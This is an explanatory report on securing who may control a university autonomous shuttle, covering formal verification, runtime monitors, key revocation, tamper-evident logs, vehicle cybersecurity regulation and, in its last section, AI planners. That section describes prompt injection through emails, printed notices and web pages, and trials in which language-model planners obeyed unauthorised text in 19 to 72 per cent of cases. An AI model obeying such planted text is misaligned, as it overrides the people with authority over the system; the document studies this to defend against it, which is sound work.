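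To test R5, the tester can replay the same trip in a simulator with two different cabin recordings and check whether the public map changes.

### A question that no program can always answer

The policy analysis so far applies only if the rules stay fixed, but some people are allowed to change who can do what. The fleet manager can put an off-shift colleague on the roster, and a technician may be able to register a new hand controller. The university might therefore want to know whether any sequence of permitted changes could give a passenger the right to drive.

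Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no program can determine, for every access-control system, whether someone could gain a particular right. They showed that an access matrix can imitate a computer if commands can add rows and columns without limit. The matrix's cells serve as memory, and its commands serve as the steps of a calculation. They arranged the commands so that someone gains the right exactly when the calculation stops. Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can determine, for every calculation, whether it stops.

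The result is about all possible systems, so it doesn't rule out an answer for a particular shuttle. Several restrictions make the question answerable. If nobody can create new principals or new things to protect, the number of possible matrices is finite, and a program can in principle search them all. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also proved that a program can answer the question if each command makes only one elementary change to the matrix.

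The university can also restrict delegation itself. For example, someone the fleet manager puts on the roster for fifteen minutes can't pass the right on, and nobody can create a role while the shuttle is in service. These limits leave so few possible changes that a solver can check the rules after each one. They are inconvenient when an unforeseen emergency calls for a new role, but being unable to work out who might end up with control would be worse.

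### Proof or testing?

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveys mathematical methods for robots and argues that testing and simulation alone are not enough to show that such robots are correct. One reason, according to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), is that the situations are too varied to test them all. Its example of a safety target is fewer than one accident per million hours. To support that with 95 per cent confidence from driving alone, the university would need about three million hours without an accident, which would take ten shuttles 68 years at twelve hours a day.

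But Leahy and colleagues also point out that engineers often can't verify a complex system directly and have to verify a model of it instead. The model can't include anything unknown about the system's surroundings. In the ROS 2 study, the fault was in the software that enforced the policy, not in the written policy, so only a test on the real software could find it. With P4, the solver found an error in the rule itself, which would have remained even if the software had followed the rule perfectly.

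Cedar's development is good evidence for using both proof and random testing. Cutler and colleagues wrote a mathematical specification of the language and found several bugs while trying to prove properties of it. They then ran the specification and the working program on many random inputs, compared the answers, and found nearly two dozen more bugs.

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 181 papers on formal methods for robots, published between 2007 and 2024. Of these, 130 used model checking, 18 used theorem proving, in which a person guides a computer through a proof, and 24 used monitors that check the robot while it runs. Thirty-one papers combined different methods, a somewhat larger share than in the 2019 survey. The counts don't measure how well the methods work, and Azaiez and colleagues warn that they may favour the three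 methods named in the search terms.

Software that learned its behaviour from data is the hardest part to verify. Only 31 of the 181 papers applied formal methods to a robot with such a component, with at most six in any year. Leahy and colleagues say that verifying the decisions of opaque AI components is an unsolved problem.

This matters less for R1, R2 and R3 because the enforcement point doesn't need a neural network, even though the shuttle's driving software may contain one that nobody can verify. The enforcement point can be a small conventional program that checks who sent a command and whether that principal has control. A program that can only brake the shuttle to a standstill can be equally simple. Engineers can analyse both programs thoroughly, but the analysis is useful only if the driving software can't bypass them. The problem returns when a learned component supplies a fact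 that the rules use. For example, a solver can't check whether the component correctly identified a person waving in the road as a police officer.

A buyer with a small budget should run the solver first, because it takes seconds and an error in the rules would undermine every later test. The takeover model is also cheap. Most of the money should go to testing the real shuttle, where the university can try every command in every role and then have the attackers try to break in. The university should ask the supplier for proofs about the kernel and the protocol, since it can't produce them itself, and have someone independent check that the proofs' assumptions match the shuttle it is buying.

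## How is it shown that the requirements still hold in service?

The tests before deployment cover one version of the shuttle's software, one set of keys and one list of staff. All three will probably change within the first year, and each change makes some of the test evidence outdated.

| Change | Evidence that expires | What the university should do |
|---|---|---|
| A remote operator resigns | The check that every login belongs to a current employee | Cancel the login, then try to use it |
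| The attendant loses a hand controller | The proof for R2, which assumes that only their owners can use the keys | Cancel the key, then check that the shuttle refuses it |
| The manufacturer updates the driving software | Tests of any function that the update could affect | Repeat those tests |
| A supplier keeps a diagnostic link after a repair | The access matrix, which has no row for that supplier | Close the link or add the row |
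| Researchers publish a new attack | The threat model, and the penetration test based on it | Ask whether the attack works on the shuttle, and test the answer |

The university needs checks that run all the time, as well as tests that it repeats after a known change, because it may not hear about every change. Its staff office tells it when someone resigns, but it may never hear about a diagnostic link that somebody forgot to close.

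### Monitoring R2 while the shuttle drives

A *runtime monitor* is a program that compares what a system does with a formal specification of what it should do. It can work online, while the system is running, or offline, on logs of earlier runs (Luckcuck, 2021, *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*). It can often reuse a specification from the design stage. For the shuttle, that specification is the formula for R2, which requires the sender of every executed driving command to be the holder of control.

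The monitor works in five steps:

1. It receives two kinds of event. The register reports each change of holder, and the steering, brakes and motor report each driving command they execute, along with its verified sender.
2. It waits 50 milliseconds and sorts the events by their time stamps, since a report from the brakes may arrive before an earlier one from the register.
3. For each executed command, it compares the sender with the holder at that moment.
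4. If they differ, or if the command has no verified sender, the verdict is "violated". Otherwise it is "no violation so far". The monitor can never conclude that R2 is satisfied for good, because the next command might break it.
5. After a violation, it acts.

| Time (s) | Event | Holder | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | The register names the remote operator | Remote operator | None |
| 0.40 | The steering executes the operator's command | Remote operator | No violation so far |
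| 0.90 | The register names the attendant | Attendant | None |
| 1.00 | The brakes execute the attendant's command | Attendant | No violation so far |
| 1.10 | The steering executes the operator's command | Attendant | Violated |

The last command was probably still waiting in a queue when the attendant took over, though it could have come from an attacker. The manufacturer should prevent these alarms by emptying the queue at every takeover. Setting the monitor to ignore such commands for a fifth of a second after a takeover would also stop the alarms, but an attacker could then send commands undetected during that time.

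The reports must come from the steering, brakes and motor themselves. If the monitor only read the enforcement point's list of approved commands, it would miss every command that bypassed the enforcement point. The monitor must also apply R2's exemption for the small program that brakes to a standstill. Otherwise, it would raise an alarm whenever a passenger pressed the stop button.

Luckcuck describes a range of responses, from logging the failure or alerting a responsible person to preventing the behaviour altogether. The enforcement point is meant to prevent unauthorised commands, and this monitor exists in case it fails. At 20 km/h, the shuttle travels another 28 centimetres before the monitor reaches a verdict. The monitor should then brake the shuttle to a standstill, remove the holder from the register and alert the fleet manager. A faulty monitor could stop the shuttle in front of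 an ambulance, so the manufacturer should first run it for a few weeks with logging only.

Several violations of the university's intentions would still get past this monitor:

- A thief uses the attendant's hand controller. The sender and the holder are both "attendant", so the verdict is "no violation so far".
- An intruder changes the register. The monitor then compares each command with the wrong holder.
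- Someone falsifies the position reading. The driving software holds control and turns the wheel itself.
- Someone connects a device directly to the steering motor, which turns without reporting a command. A second check could compare the wheel's angle with the reported commands.

A lack of alarms could mean that the monitor has crashed. To check that it is still working, the attendant could send the stationary shuttle one unauthorised command each morning in the depot and confirm that the alarm sounds.

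Luckcuck points out that the monitor takes up memory, processor time and perhaps network capacity. But monitoring can test the assumptions behind the earlier proofs. One program could compare the shuttle's clock with satellite time, and another could check that the remote desk and the vehicle show the same holder. R3 suits offline monitoring. Every night, a program could compare the day's takeovers with the shift roster and list any by people who were off duty.

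### How long a cancelled key keeps working

Suppose the attendant leaves the hand controller on a bench at 12:00, notices at 12:10 that it is missing and phones the fleet manager, who cancels its key at 12:14. The shuttle downloads the list of cancelled keys every 30 seconds and checks the holder's key every second. A thief who picked up the controller at once could have used it for up to 14 minutes and 31 seconds. The computers account for only 31 seconds of that, so downloading the list more often would hardly help. An alarm that sounds when the controller is more than ten metres from the attendant might save ten minutes.

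The 31 seconds also depend on the radio link. The threat model allows an attacker to block messages, so a thief could prevent the shuttle from learning about the cancellation. The remedy is to have every stored permission expire 15 minutes after the shuttle's last contact with the university. The longest delay is then 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, and the university can write it as a requirement:

`G(cancelled(k) → G[900,∞) ¬accepted(k))`

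The formula means that from 900 seconds after key k is cancelled, the shuttle never accepts a command under that key. It assumes that nobody reinstates the key. The time limit needs a timer that nobody can set back, because a thief who could do so could extend the permission.

With this limit, a twenty-minute network failure leaves the attendant unable to drive the shuttle off the road. The university could set the limit to an hour instead, but a thief who blocks the radio could then also control the shuttle for up to an hour. The passengers' stop button should keep working in any case, since it needs no permission.

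A cancellation may take effect while the person is driving. If the shuttle then ignored the person's commands, it would be moving with nobody in control. It should brake to a standstill before ending that person's control.

People who leave often have more than one login. A former remote operator might still have an account on the university's network, another on the desk and a third on the manufacturer's support website. Once a month, someone should compare all the accounts with the current staff lists of the university and its suppliers. A technician's access should end automatically when each repair is finished, so that nobody has to remember to cancel it.

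### A log that reveals tampering

R6 prohibits anyone in an operating role from altering the record of takeovers and data access. Access controls can enforce this until an intruder bypasses them. A *tamper-evident log* lets an investigator detect changes afterwards, though it doesn't prevent them.

The usual method links the entries with a *hash function*, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two texts that have the same fingerprint. The fingerprint of entry number n is:

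`hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)`

Here eₙ is the entry, hₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint stored with the previous entry, and ‖ means "followed by". Suppose an operator who hit a bollard changes entry 40 so that it names the attendant. The fingerprint stored with entry 40 no longer matches its text. If the operator recalculates that fingerprint, the one stored with entry 41 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

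An intruder with full control of the log could alter an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. The shuttle should therefore send its latest fingerprint once a minute to somebody outside the operating team, such as the university's auditor. The recalculated log won't match the auditor's copy. Only entries since the last transmission remain unprotected, and a missing transmission is a reason to investigate. When old entries reach the end of their retention period, the shuttle can delete them and keep the fingerprint of the last one deleted, so the rest of the log can still be checked.

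The method can't detect an entry that was false when the shuttle wrote it, or an event that the shuttle never recorded.

### What the authorities ask for

The university can monitor its own shuttle, but not the manufacturer's servers or the people who can sign an update. Regulators try to cover these. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer needs a certificate for its *cyber security management system* and approval of the vehicle type before it can sell vehicles of that type. The management system consists of the processes, responsibilities and governance with which the manufacturer handles the risk of attacks.

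For the vehicle type, the authority checks documents to see whether the manufacturer has assessed the risks, designed suitable protection and arranged to detect attacks and log data about them. The authority or its technical service then tests a vehicle to verify that it has the documented measures. The tests are done by sampling and concentrate on the risks that the assessment rated as high.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to monitor continually for attacks and new vulnerabilities, including in vehicles already on the road. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results and confirm that its protective measures still work. The certificate lasts three years at most, and the authority can withdraw it earlier. If it expires or is withdrawn, the vehicle's approval may be withdrawn too.

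Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so each authority has to tell the others how it assesses manufacturers. The Italian Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022) describes the ministry's methods, with separate workflows for the certificate and the vehicle.

An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including staff who abuse their privileges, messages from impostors and unauthorised deletion of event logs. Among the countermeasures are security controls on remote access and the principle of *least privilege*, which gives each person only the access their job requires. However, the regulation leaves other laws to determine who is authorised to access a vehicle's functions and data. A shuttle with excellent access controls might therefore be approved even if the wrong people are authorised to drive it.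 The regulation also sets no fixed deadline for dealing with a threat, requiring only that the manufacturer do so "within a reasonable timeframe".

The corresponding engineering standard, *ISO/SAE 21434*, sets out how an organisation manages cybersecurity from a vehicle's concept to its decommissioning, without prescribing particular technologies. The requirements of Regulation No. 155 map closely to it, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under the regulation, so they have to pass security requirements on to their suppliers. Clause 7 of the standard helps by covering agreements on which party is responsible for what.

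Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the manufacturer must assess before each software update whether the existing test results still cover the modified vehicle. The university faces the same question with its own tests. The manufacturer must also record the purpose of the update, the functions it may affect and whether it has passed verification.

The regulation's full Spanish text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), also requires protection against forged or altered updates and a process for informing the vehicle's user. Because informing users is weaker than asking for their approval, the university should require in its contract that updates wait for its approval. A certificate for the update process lasts three years, as under Regulation No. 155, but existing vehicle approvals remain valid if it expires. A later version, the 01 series of amendments, may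 require changes to the manufacturer's system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), so a buyer should ask which version a certificate refers to.

Two gaps matter for a shuttle. Expert groups reviewing the UN rules for automated vehicles concluded that urban shuttles might need their own vehicle category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation No. 155 defines a phase that lasts until the last vehicle of a type leaves service, but a paper in the GlobalAutoRegs register raises the question of what legal basis the duties in that phase have after production ends. A small manufacturer may stop production long before the university stops using its shuttle, so the contract should state for how many years the manufacturer will provide security fixes.

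### Auditing the company or testing the vehicle

The Vehicle Certification Agency describes both regulations as "audit based". Its staff assess the manufacturer's management system and interview the people involved. Such an audit can show that staff follow a procedure for cancelling the keys of people who leave, but only a test can show whether the shuttle refuses a cancelled key. The test result applies to one vehicle with one version of its software.

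The main argument for audits is that they provide evidence about the future. A test result may no longer hold after the next update, but a manufacturer that reliably checks its updates will probably check the next one too. Nobody can test for an attack that hasn't been discovered yet, so the university depends on how quickly the manufacturer responds when one is. An auditor can also check things that a vehicle test can't, such as whether two people approve each update as required.

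A careful organisation can still sell a shuttle that accepts a cancelled key, and auditors can miss failures even in the organisation's process. Suppose the manufacturer forgets to cancel the keys of one leaver in twenty. An auditor who checks ten leavers at random has only about a 40 per cent chance of finding a forgotten key. Trying every leaver's key on the shuttle would find all the forgotten keys that still work on it in an afternoon.

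The new UN rules for automated driving depend more on a safety management system, a safety case and reports from service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This reliance on audits and monitoring suits driving, where no list of tests could include every traffic situation. It suits access rules less well, because the shuttle's takeover policy has only 112 cases and the university can retest them all after an update. The university should insist on tests for R1 to R4, and rely on audits for the manufacturer's servers and signing keys, which it can't test itself.

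### An argument for R3

By now the university has a solver's proof, track tests, a penetration test, monitor logs and the manufacturer's certificates. These can be used as evidence in an *assurance case*, which the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, defines as a claim about some property of a system, together with the arguments and evidence that support the claim. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is that the system is acceptably safe.

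*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides reusable patterns for such arguments. The guidance comes from the University of York, and a revised version appeared in July 2026. The top claim in the argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it, one for operation within the defined operating context and one for operation outside it. Each is broken down further until evidence can support it directly. The guidance presents the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, strategies, context and evidence.

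The diagrams also mark points that need a separate argument for confidence. For example, a claim that the design handles every hazardous scenario is worth little unless someone also shows that the list of scenarios is complete.

For R3, the top claim would be that in normal service, only the attendant or an on-shift remote operator can take over from the driving software. The context consists of the threat model, the software version and the definition of "normal service". Takeovers in emergencies and in the workshop need claims of their own, much as SACE treats operation outside the defined context separately. Five smaller claims support the top one:

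| Claim | Evidence | Renew the evidence when |
|---|---|---|
| The written rules give nobody else a takeover | The solver finds no forbidden case | Someone edits a rule |
| The shuttle applies the rules as written | All 112 takeover attempts gave the right result | The software changes |
| No takeover bypasses the enforcement point | Design review and penetration test | Someone adds a part or a connection |
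| Only their owners can use the keys | Protocol proof, key storage tests and timed cancellations | A key or its owner leaves |
| The roster and the clock are correct | Monthly staff comparison and clock monitor | The month ends or the clock alarm sounds |

If any of the five is false, the top claim may be false too. The confidence argument for the first row would have to show that the university gave the solver the right forbidden cases.

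The third column is an addition to SACE, whose scope ends when the system enters service. Without this column, the document would describe the shuttle only as it was on its first day of service. The fleet manager can use the column to look up which evidence an update has made invalid, and suspend remote driving until someone renews that evidence.

An assurance case can also create false confidence, since the people who write it usually want the system to pass. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died, found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The university should therefore pay someone outside the project to look for flaws in each row of the argument before relying on it.

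### Three failures in service

In July 2015, two researchers showed that they could remotely control functions of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it. The car did not meet the requirement behind R2, that it execute driving commands only from the person in control. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. The company could not install the fix wirelessly, so owners had to install it themselves with a USB stick or visit a dealer.

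The Oslo buses had the opposite problem, since the connection that let Yutong send fixes by radio could in theory also let it stop a bus. According to ScandAsia, this access was legitimate and served maintenance. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) adds that the systems were barely concealed, which would be odd for a deliberate backdoor, and that the bus was easy to isolate because only one access point led to its critical functions.

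As far as these reports show, no one had broken a rule. There seems to have been no requirement that limited the maintenance link to maintenance. Ruter found the problem only because it tested a bus it already had. According to Newsday, it responded with plans for stricter security requirements. Before buying the shuttle, the university could ask the supplier for a list of every outside connection and the functions each can reach, and then check the list against the vehicle.

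The third failure, the Austin school bus case of January 2026, involved no outsider. A Waymo car had correctly stopped, but a remote agent's wrong answer let it proceed. Tests of the driving software alone would not have revealed this mistake, because it arose in the exchange between the software and a person. The system lacked a second check for answers that contradict the car's sensor data. A fleet that added this check would have to test the software and the agents together.

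### Restricting who may supply the connection

Ruter tried to limit what a supplier could do through its connection. The United States has gone further by restricting which companies may supply the technology. The Commerce Department's Connected Vehicle Rule, which took effect in March 2025, covers communication hardware and software, as well as automated driving software, from companies owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of China or Russia. Mondaq's *BIS Issues New General Authorization 3, Creating A “Trusted Supplier” Program* describes the rule's aim as preventing those countries from extracting data or manipulating vehicles remotely. BIS is the department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

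The US ban on Chinese software in connected cars begins with model year 2027. Carmakers had to start certifying their software on 17 March 2026, and the ban extends to connectivity hardware by 2029, according to Jacobs, in *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul*. Software could remain in use if its Chinese owner transferred it to a non-Chinese owner before the March deadline. This exception is hard to justify on security grounds alone because the code can stay the same, although the transfer does change who writes the next update.

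The rule has already affected cars that had been on sale for years. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Ford was seeking authorisation to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus. Polestar, which belongs to the Chinese group Geely, will stop selling cars in the United States from model year 2027, according to Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026). Power Progress infers from the different treatment of Volvo, another Geely brand, that the government isn't looking specifically at ownership, but this is doubtful because ownership is one of the rule's tests.

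On 18 June 2026, BIS created a registry of approved suppliers. Suppliers can apply directly, and BIS decides case by case whether their products pose an unacceptable risk. If BIS approves, carmakers may use the product without an individual authorisation, but they still have to declare it. If BIS later removes the supplier, the prohibitions return (Mondaq, *Commerce Establishes Approved Supplier Registry Under Connected Vehicles Rule*), so manufacturers have to keep checking the registry. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, July 2026) describes proposed legislation that would add ownership thresholds and could affect even carmakers headquartered outside China.

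There is a reasonable case for judging the supplier as well as the product, because no buyer can inspect all the code in a vehicle, an update can replace the code after the inspection, and a government may be able to compel a company under its jurisdiction to misuse its access. But tracing the origin of code is also difficult. Jacobs reports that many suppliers refuse to share source code, which they regard as their intellectual property.

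An approved supplier can also lose a signing key or employ a dishonest technician. If the supplier's link can stop every shuttle in a fleet, anyone who gains control of the link can stop them too. The university would still need its own switch to disconnect the link, and a test that the shuttle drives safely and the stop button works while the link is disconnected.

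## What changes when an AI model plans the system's actions?

Suppose the university adds a language model to the shuttle. The model reads the day's bookings and the transport office's email, then plans which stops to serve, and the driving software follows the plan. A lecturer writes, "Please have the shuttle collect my visitors at the loading yard at ten." The lecturer has no authority over the route, but the model adds the loading yard to the plan.

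Nobody has forged a message or stolen a key. The driving software holds control and sends every steering command itself, so R2 is satisfied and its runtime monitor reports no violation. R3 doesn't apply because nobody has taken over.

This happens because a language model receives instructions and observations through the same channel. The fleet manager's orders, the lecturer's email and the words on a road sign all reach it as text in one input. In conventional software, a false speed reading can make the shuttle brake at the wrong moment, but it can't add a stop to the route. Any sentence in a language model's input might do either. Developers can mark which passages are instructions and train the model to follow only those, but this makes mistakes rarer without ruling them out. Security engineers call it *prompt injection* when someone deliberately plants text for the model to mistake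 for instructions.

The shuttle therefore needs a seventh requirement, R7, that it carry out a planned action only if a principal with authority over the route has approved it.

### A mission with a signature

AuthGuard-R, which Chepuri and Srivastava published as a preprint in September 2026, lets the language model propose actions but never authorise them. Before the robot starts, an authorised principal signs a structured *mission* that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, numerical limits such as a top speed, and an expiry time. A program drafts the mission from a request in ordinary language and prompts for clarification where needed. For example, the operator can't sign "bring the package to the office" until it is clear which package and which office are meant.

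The design also attaches a *provenance label* to each value that reaches the planner, recording its source, such as the operator, a supervisor, a trusted sensor, the camera, a retrieved document or the model itself. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position, but only an authenticated operator or supervisor may set the destination. The label doesn't indicate whether a value is true, so information from an accurate notice on a wall still gets the label "camera".

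Another program converts each of the model's proposals into a standard form. The authorisation check accepts the proposal only if

`a ∈ Π_M(s, t)`

Here a is the proposed action, M the mission, s the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and t the time. Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions the mission permits in that state at that time. In effect, this is an attribute-based rule that also depends on where each value came from. An action belongs to the set only if it passes every part of the check, from the robot's identity to the source of the destination. The set changes during the mission, so an action permitted before the robot picks up a package can be forbidden after delivery.

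The robot executes the action only if the separate safety check accepts it too.

In Chepuri and Srivastava's main example, an operator asks a hospital robot to carry medicine package P₁ from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The mission allows the robot to use the public corridor and its obstacle sensors, but not to record video or deliver to any other station. On the way, the robot's camera reads a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The table adds a few proposals to their example.

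| The model proposes to | Authorisation check | Safety check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry P₁ to Station 101 at 14:10 | Accepts | Accepts | The robot goes |
| Carry P₁ to Station 103 | Rejects: the destination came from the camera | Accepts | The robot doesn't go |
| Record video at Station 101 | Rejects: the mission doesn't include recording | Accepts | No recording |
| Carry P₁ to Station 101 at 14:40 | Rejects: the mission has expired | Accepts | The robot doesn't go |
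| Drive on while a patient blocks the corridor | Accepts | Rejects | The robot waits |
| Carry P₁ to Station 103 after the operator signs a new mission | Accepts | Accepts | The robot goes |

The notice may be genuine. In that case the robot can stop and ask, and the operator can sign a new version of the mission that replaces the old one. But the medicine waits in the corridor until somebody answers.

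For the shuttle, the fleet manager could sign a mission each morning that lists the approved stops and the hours of service. R7 then becomes:

`G(executed(a) → a ∈ Π_M(s, t))`

This is a trace property, so the monitor for R2 could check it too. The lecturer's email can still lead the model to propose the loading yard, but the shuttle won't go there unless the fleet manager adds that stop.

Road signs are harder because some of them do have authority. The shuttle must obey a "road closed" sign even though the sign has no digital signature. The university could let text from the camera remove options but never add any. The shuttle would then stop or take another approved route when it saw the sign. A fake sign could delay the shuttle but not send it onto an unapproved route.

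### What the 240 trials tested

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested seven legitimate actions and eleven unauthorised ones that they had chosen to be physically safe. A safety check alone therefore allowed all eleven unauthorised actions. The two checks together blocked all eleven and allowed the seven legitimate actions.

The next experiment used real language models as planners in 240 trials, 120 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 120 with the much smaller open model Qwen2.5 7B. In each trial, text from a source without authority contradicted the signed mission.

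| Planner | Trials | Planner followed the unauthorised text | Authorisation check rejected the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 120 | 23 (19%) | 23 of 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 120 | 86 (72%) | 86 of 86 |
| Both | 240 | 109 (45%) | 109 of 109 |

The 109 rejections are weaker evidence than 109 different tests would be, because the check applies fixed rules and the rejected actions fall into only five categories, such as a wrong destination or a wrong object. For example, 17 of Claude Haiku's 23 deviations involved the wrong object, so rejecting the later ones mostly repeated an earlier test.

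A university that relied on the planning model's own resistance would have had deviations in about one in five trials with one model and nearly three in four with the other. The authorisation check gave the same protection with both models.

A mathematical proof supports the design more strongly than the trials do. It shows that the check never accepts an action outside the signed mission, whatever the model proposes, as long as the program that tests membership in Π_M is correct and nobody can forge a signature or defeat the hash function. The proof assumes that an attacker may control the planner completely but can't send commands that bypass the check.

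The proof does not establish that the mission itself is correct, as one early trial showed. The robot was supposed to return to base only if its battery was low, but the mission omitted that condition. The check enforced the mission as written and so accepted an unwarranted return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the check rejected the same action.

The check also depends on the output of other programs. If the positioning system reports that the robot is in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the check will approve a delivery to the wrong room. If the program that converts the model's proposals confuses two actions, the check may approve one while the robot performs the other.

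The results are preliminary. Chepuri and Srivastava tested proposed actions as data. They have not yet run the design in a full simulator or on a ROS 2 robot, or compared it with other defences at scale.

Even a perfect check leaves the model some choices, and unauthorised text can influence them. If the mission allows two corridors, a notice may determine which one the robot takes. A mission that allowed delivery to "any nurse station" would have permitted the detour to Station 103. Narrow missions give better protection, but the operator has to sign a new one whenever plans change.

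### Authority that can only shrink

Software agents without wheels raise the same problem. Suppose the fleet manager asks an AI agent to prepare Monday's timetable, and this planning agent asks a second agent to look up lecture times. Each should receive only part of the authority of whoever gave it the job:

| Principal | May do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet manager | Change any timetable, recall the shuttle, read lecture times and location data | While employed in that role |
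| Planning agent | Change Monday's timetable, read lecture times | One hour |
| Search agent | Read lecture times | Ten minutes |

If A stands for a principal's set of permissions, the rule is:

`A(search agent) ⊆ A(planning agent) ⊆ A(fleet manager)`

The planning agent can't pass on the right to recall the shuttle because it never had that right. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to carry this information along a chain of people and agents so that authority shrinks at each step.

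If a web page misleads the search agent, the rule limits what the agent can do, because its permissions only let it read lecture times. But the search agent sends its answer to the planning agent, which can change the timetable. If the answer contains "cancel all Monday trips" and the planning agent complies, it has used its authority to carry out an instruction from a web page. Computer scientists have called this the "confused deputy" problem since 1988. Provenance labels can help if the answer keeps the label "retrieved document" when it returns to the planning agent and the timetable server refuses changes with that label.

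Each agent also needs its own identity. People often share their passwords with agents because it is quick. If the planning agent used the fleet manager's login, the record under R6 would list the agent's changes as the manager's, and the university couldn't cancel the agent's access without locking the manager out. NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates them. It also warns against keys that stay valid for a long time, because anyone who finds such a key can use it.

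### Permission for each tool call

A *tool call* is a model's request that another program do something, such as send an email or change a file. The system can't approve these calls at login, because the agent chooses its steps as it works. The enforcement point should therefore check the details of each call before allowing or refusing it. For example, the planning agent may publish Monday's timetable but not Tuesday's, so a call to publish Tuesday's should fail.

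Asking the fleet manager to approve every call would be a poor substitute. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people get so many requests that they click "allow" by reflex. Approving a mission once, in advance, avoids most of these requests, because the system then asks again only when a call falls outside the mission or carries a high risk.

AuthGuard-R requires more approvals for riskier actions. Driving through a public corridor may need one person's approval, while entering a restricted area may need two people's and handling hazardous material may need several. The model can't lower the risk category by describing the action differently, because the category depends on the standard form of the action. Each approval should apply to one exact action, so a supervisor who lets the robot into one restricted room has not approved entry to the others.

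The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for AI models to find and use outside tools and data. Its authorisation rules let a client program make requests to restricted servers on behalf of the data's owner. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes these rules optional and applies them at the connection level. The rules build on OAuth, a standard under which a service issues a *token* that specifies what its bearer may access.

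The protocol also limits how a token can be misused. According to den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec*, clients must name the server they want a token for, so a token for a travel-planning server should not work on an email server. The protocol's 28 July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires servers to publish the details clients need to find the right authorisation service. It also discourages an older way for clients to register themselves, which it keeps only for compatibility.

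A valid token shows that the agent may use the timetable server, but not whether the fleet manager wanted this particular change or whether the idea came from a web page. The university would still need its own check on each call, behind the MCP connection.

### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would cover how access systems distinguish agents from people, how to link an agent to the user it works for, and how to log the agent's actions. It would also track the origin of prompts and data so that access decisions can take it into account. AuthGuard-R's provenance labels have the same purpose.

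Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside organisations, where the owner can see and control them, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The first phase would therefore exclude a visitor's AI assistant that tries to book the shuttle.

One of their open questions is how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. This is easier for the shuttle, whose stops the university can list, than for an office assistant whose user might ask for almost anything.

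Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session scheduled for November. The NIST centre in charge, the NCCoE, now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI", as in the title of its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre has released a summary of the comments and is still accepting more, with no deadline. It plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but a university can't refer to that guide in a contract it signs today.

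NIST separately asked for views on how to secure agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others favoured unique credentials for agents, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. Some of these companies sell identity products, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the approach works. Respondents also agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but don't yet cover agents fully.

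### Levels named after the user

Researchers have also proposed levels of autonomy for agents. Feng and colleagues define five in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user directs every action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take control at any point |
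| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, meets a high risk or needs approval |
| L5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and use an emergency off switch |

These levels are closer to permissions than SAE's are. At L2 the user has the right to take over, and at L5 the user can only read the logs and switch the agent off. But no level specifies who the user is or which tools and data the agent may use. An L5 agent that can only read lecture times is much less dangerous than an L1 agent that can drive the shuttle, especially if an unauthorized person is giving the L1 agent orders.

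At L4, the user may set the conditions under which the agent must ask for approval. Anyone who can edit those conditions can remove the approvals, so the access matrix also needs an entry for this right. Feng and colleagues also do not specify what should happen after someone uses the off switch at L5. If the planning agent stops halfway through publishing a timetable, some stops may show the new times and others the old ones. The university could require the server to restore the last complete version.

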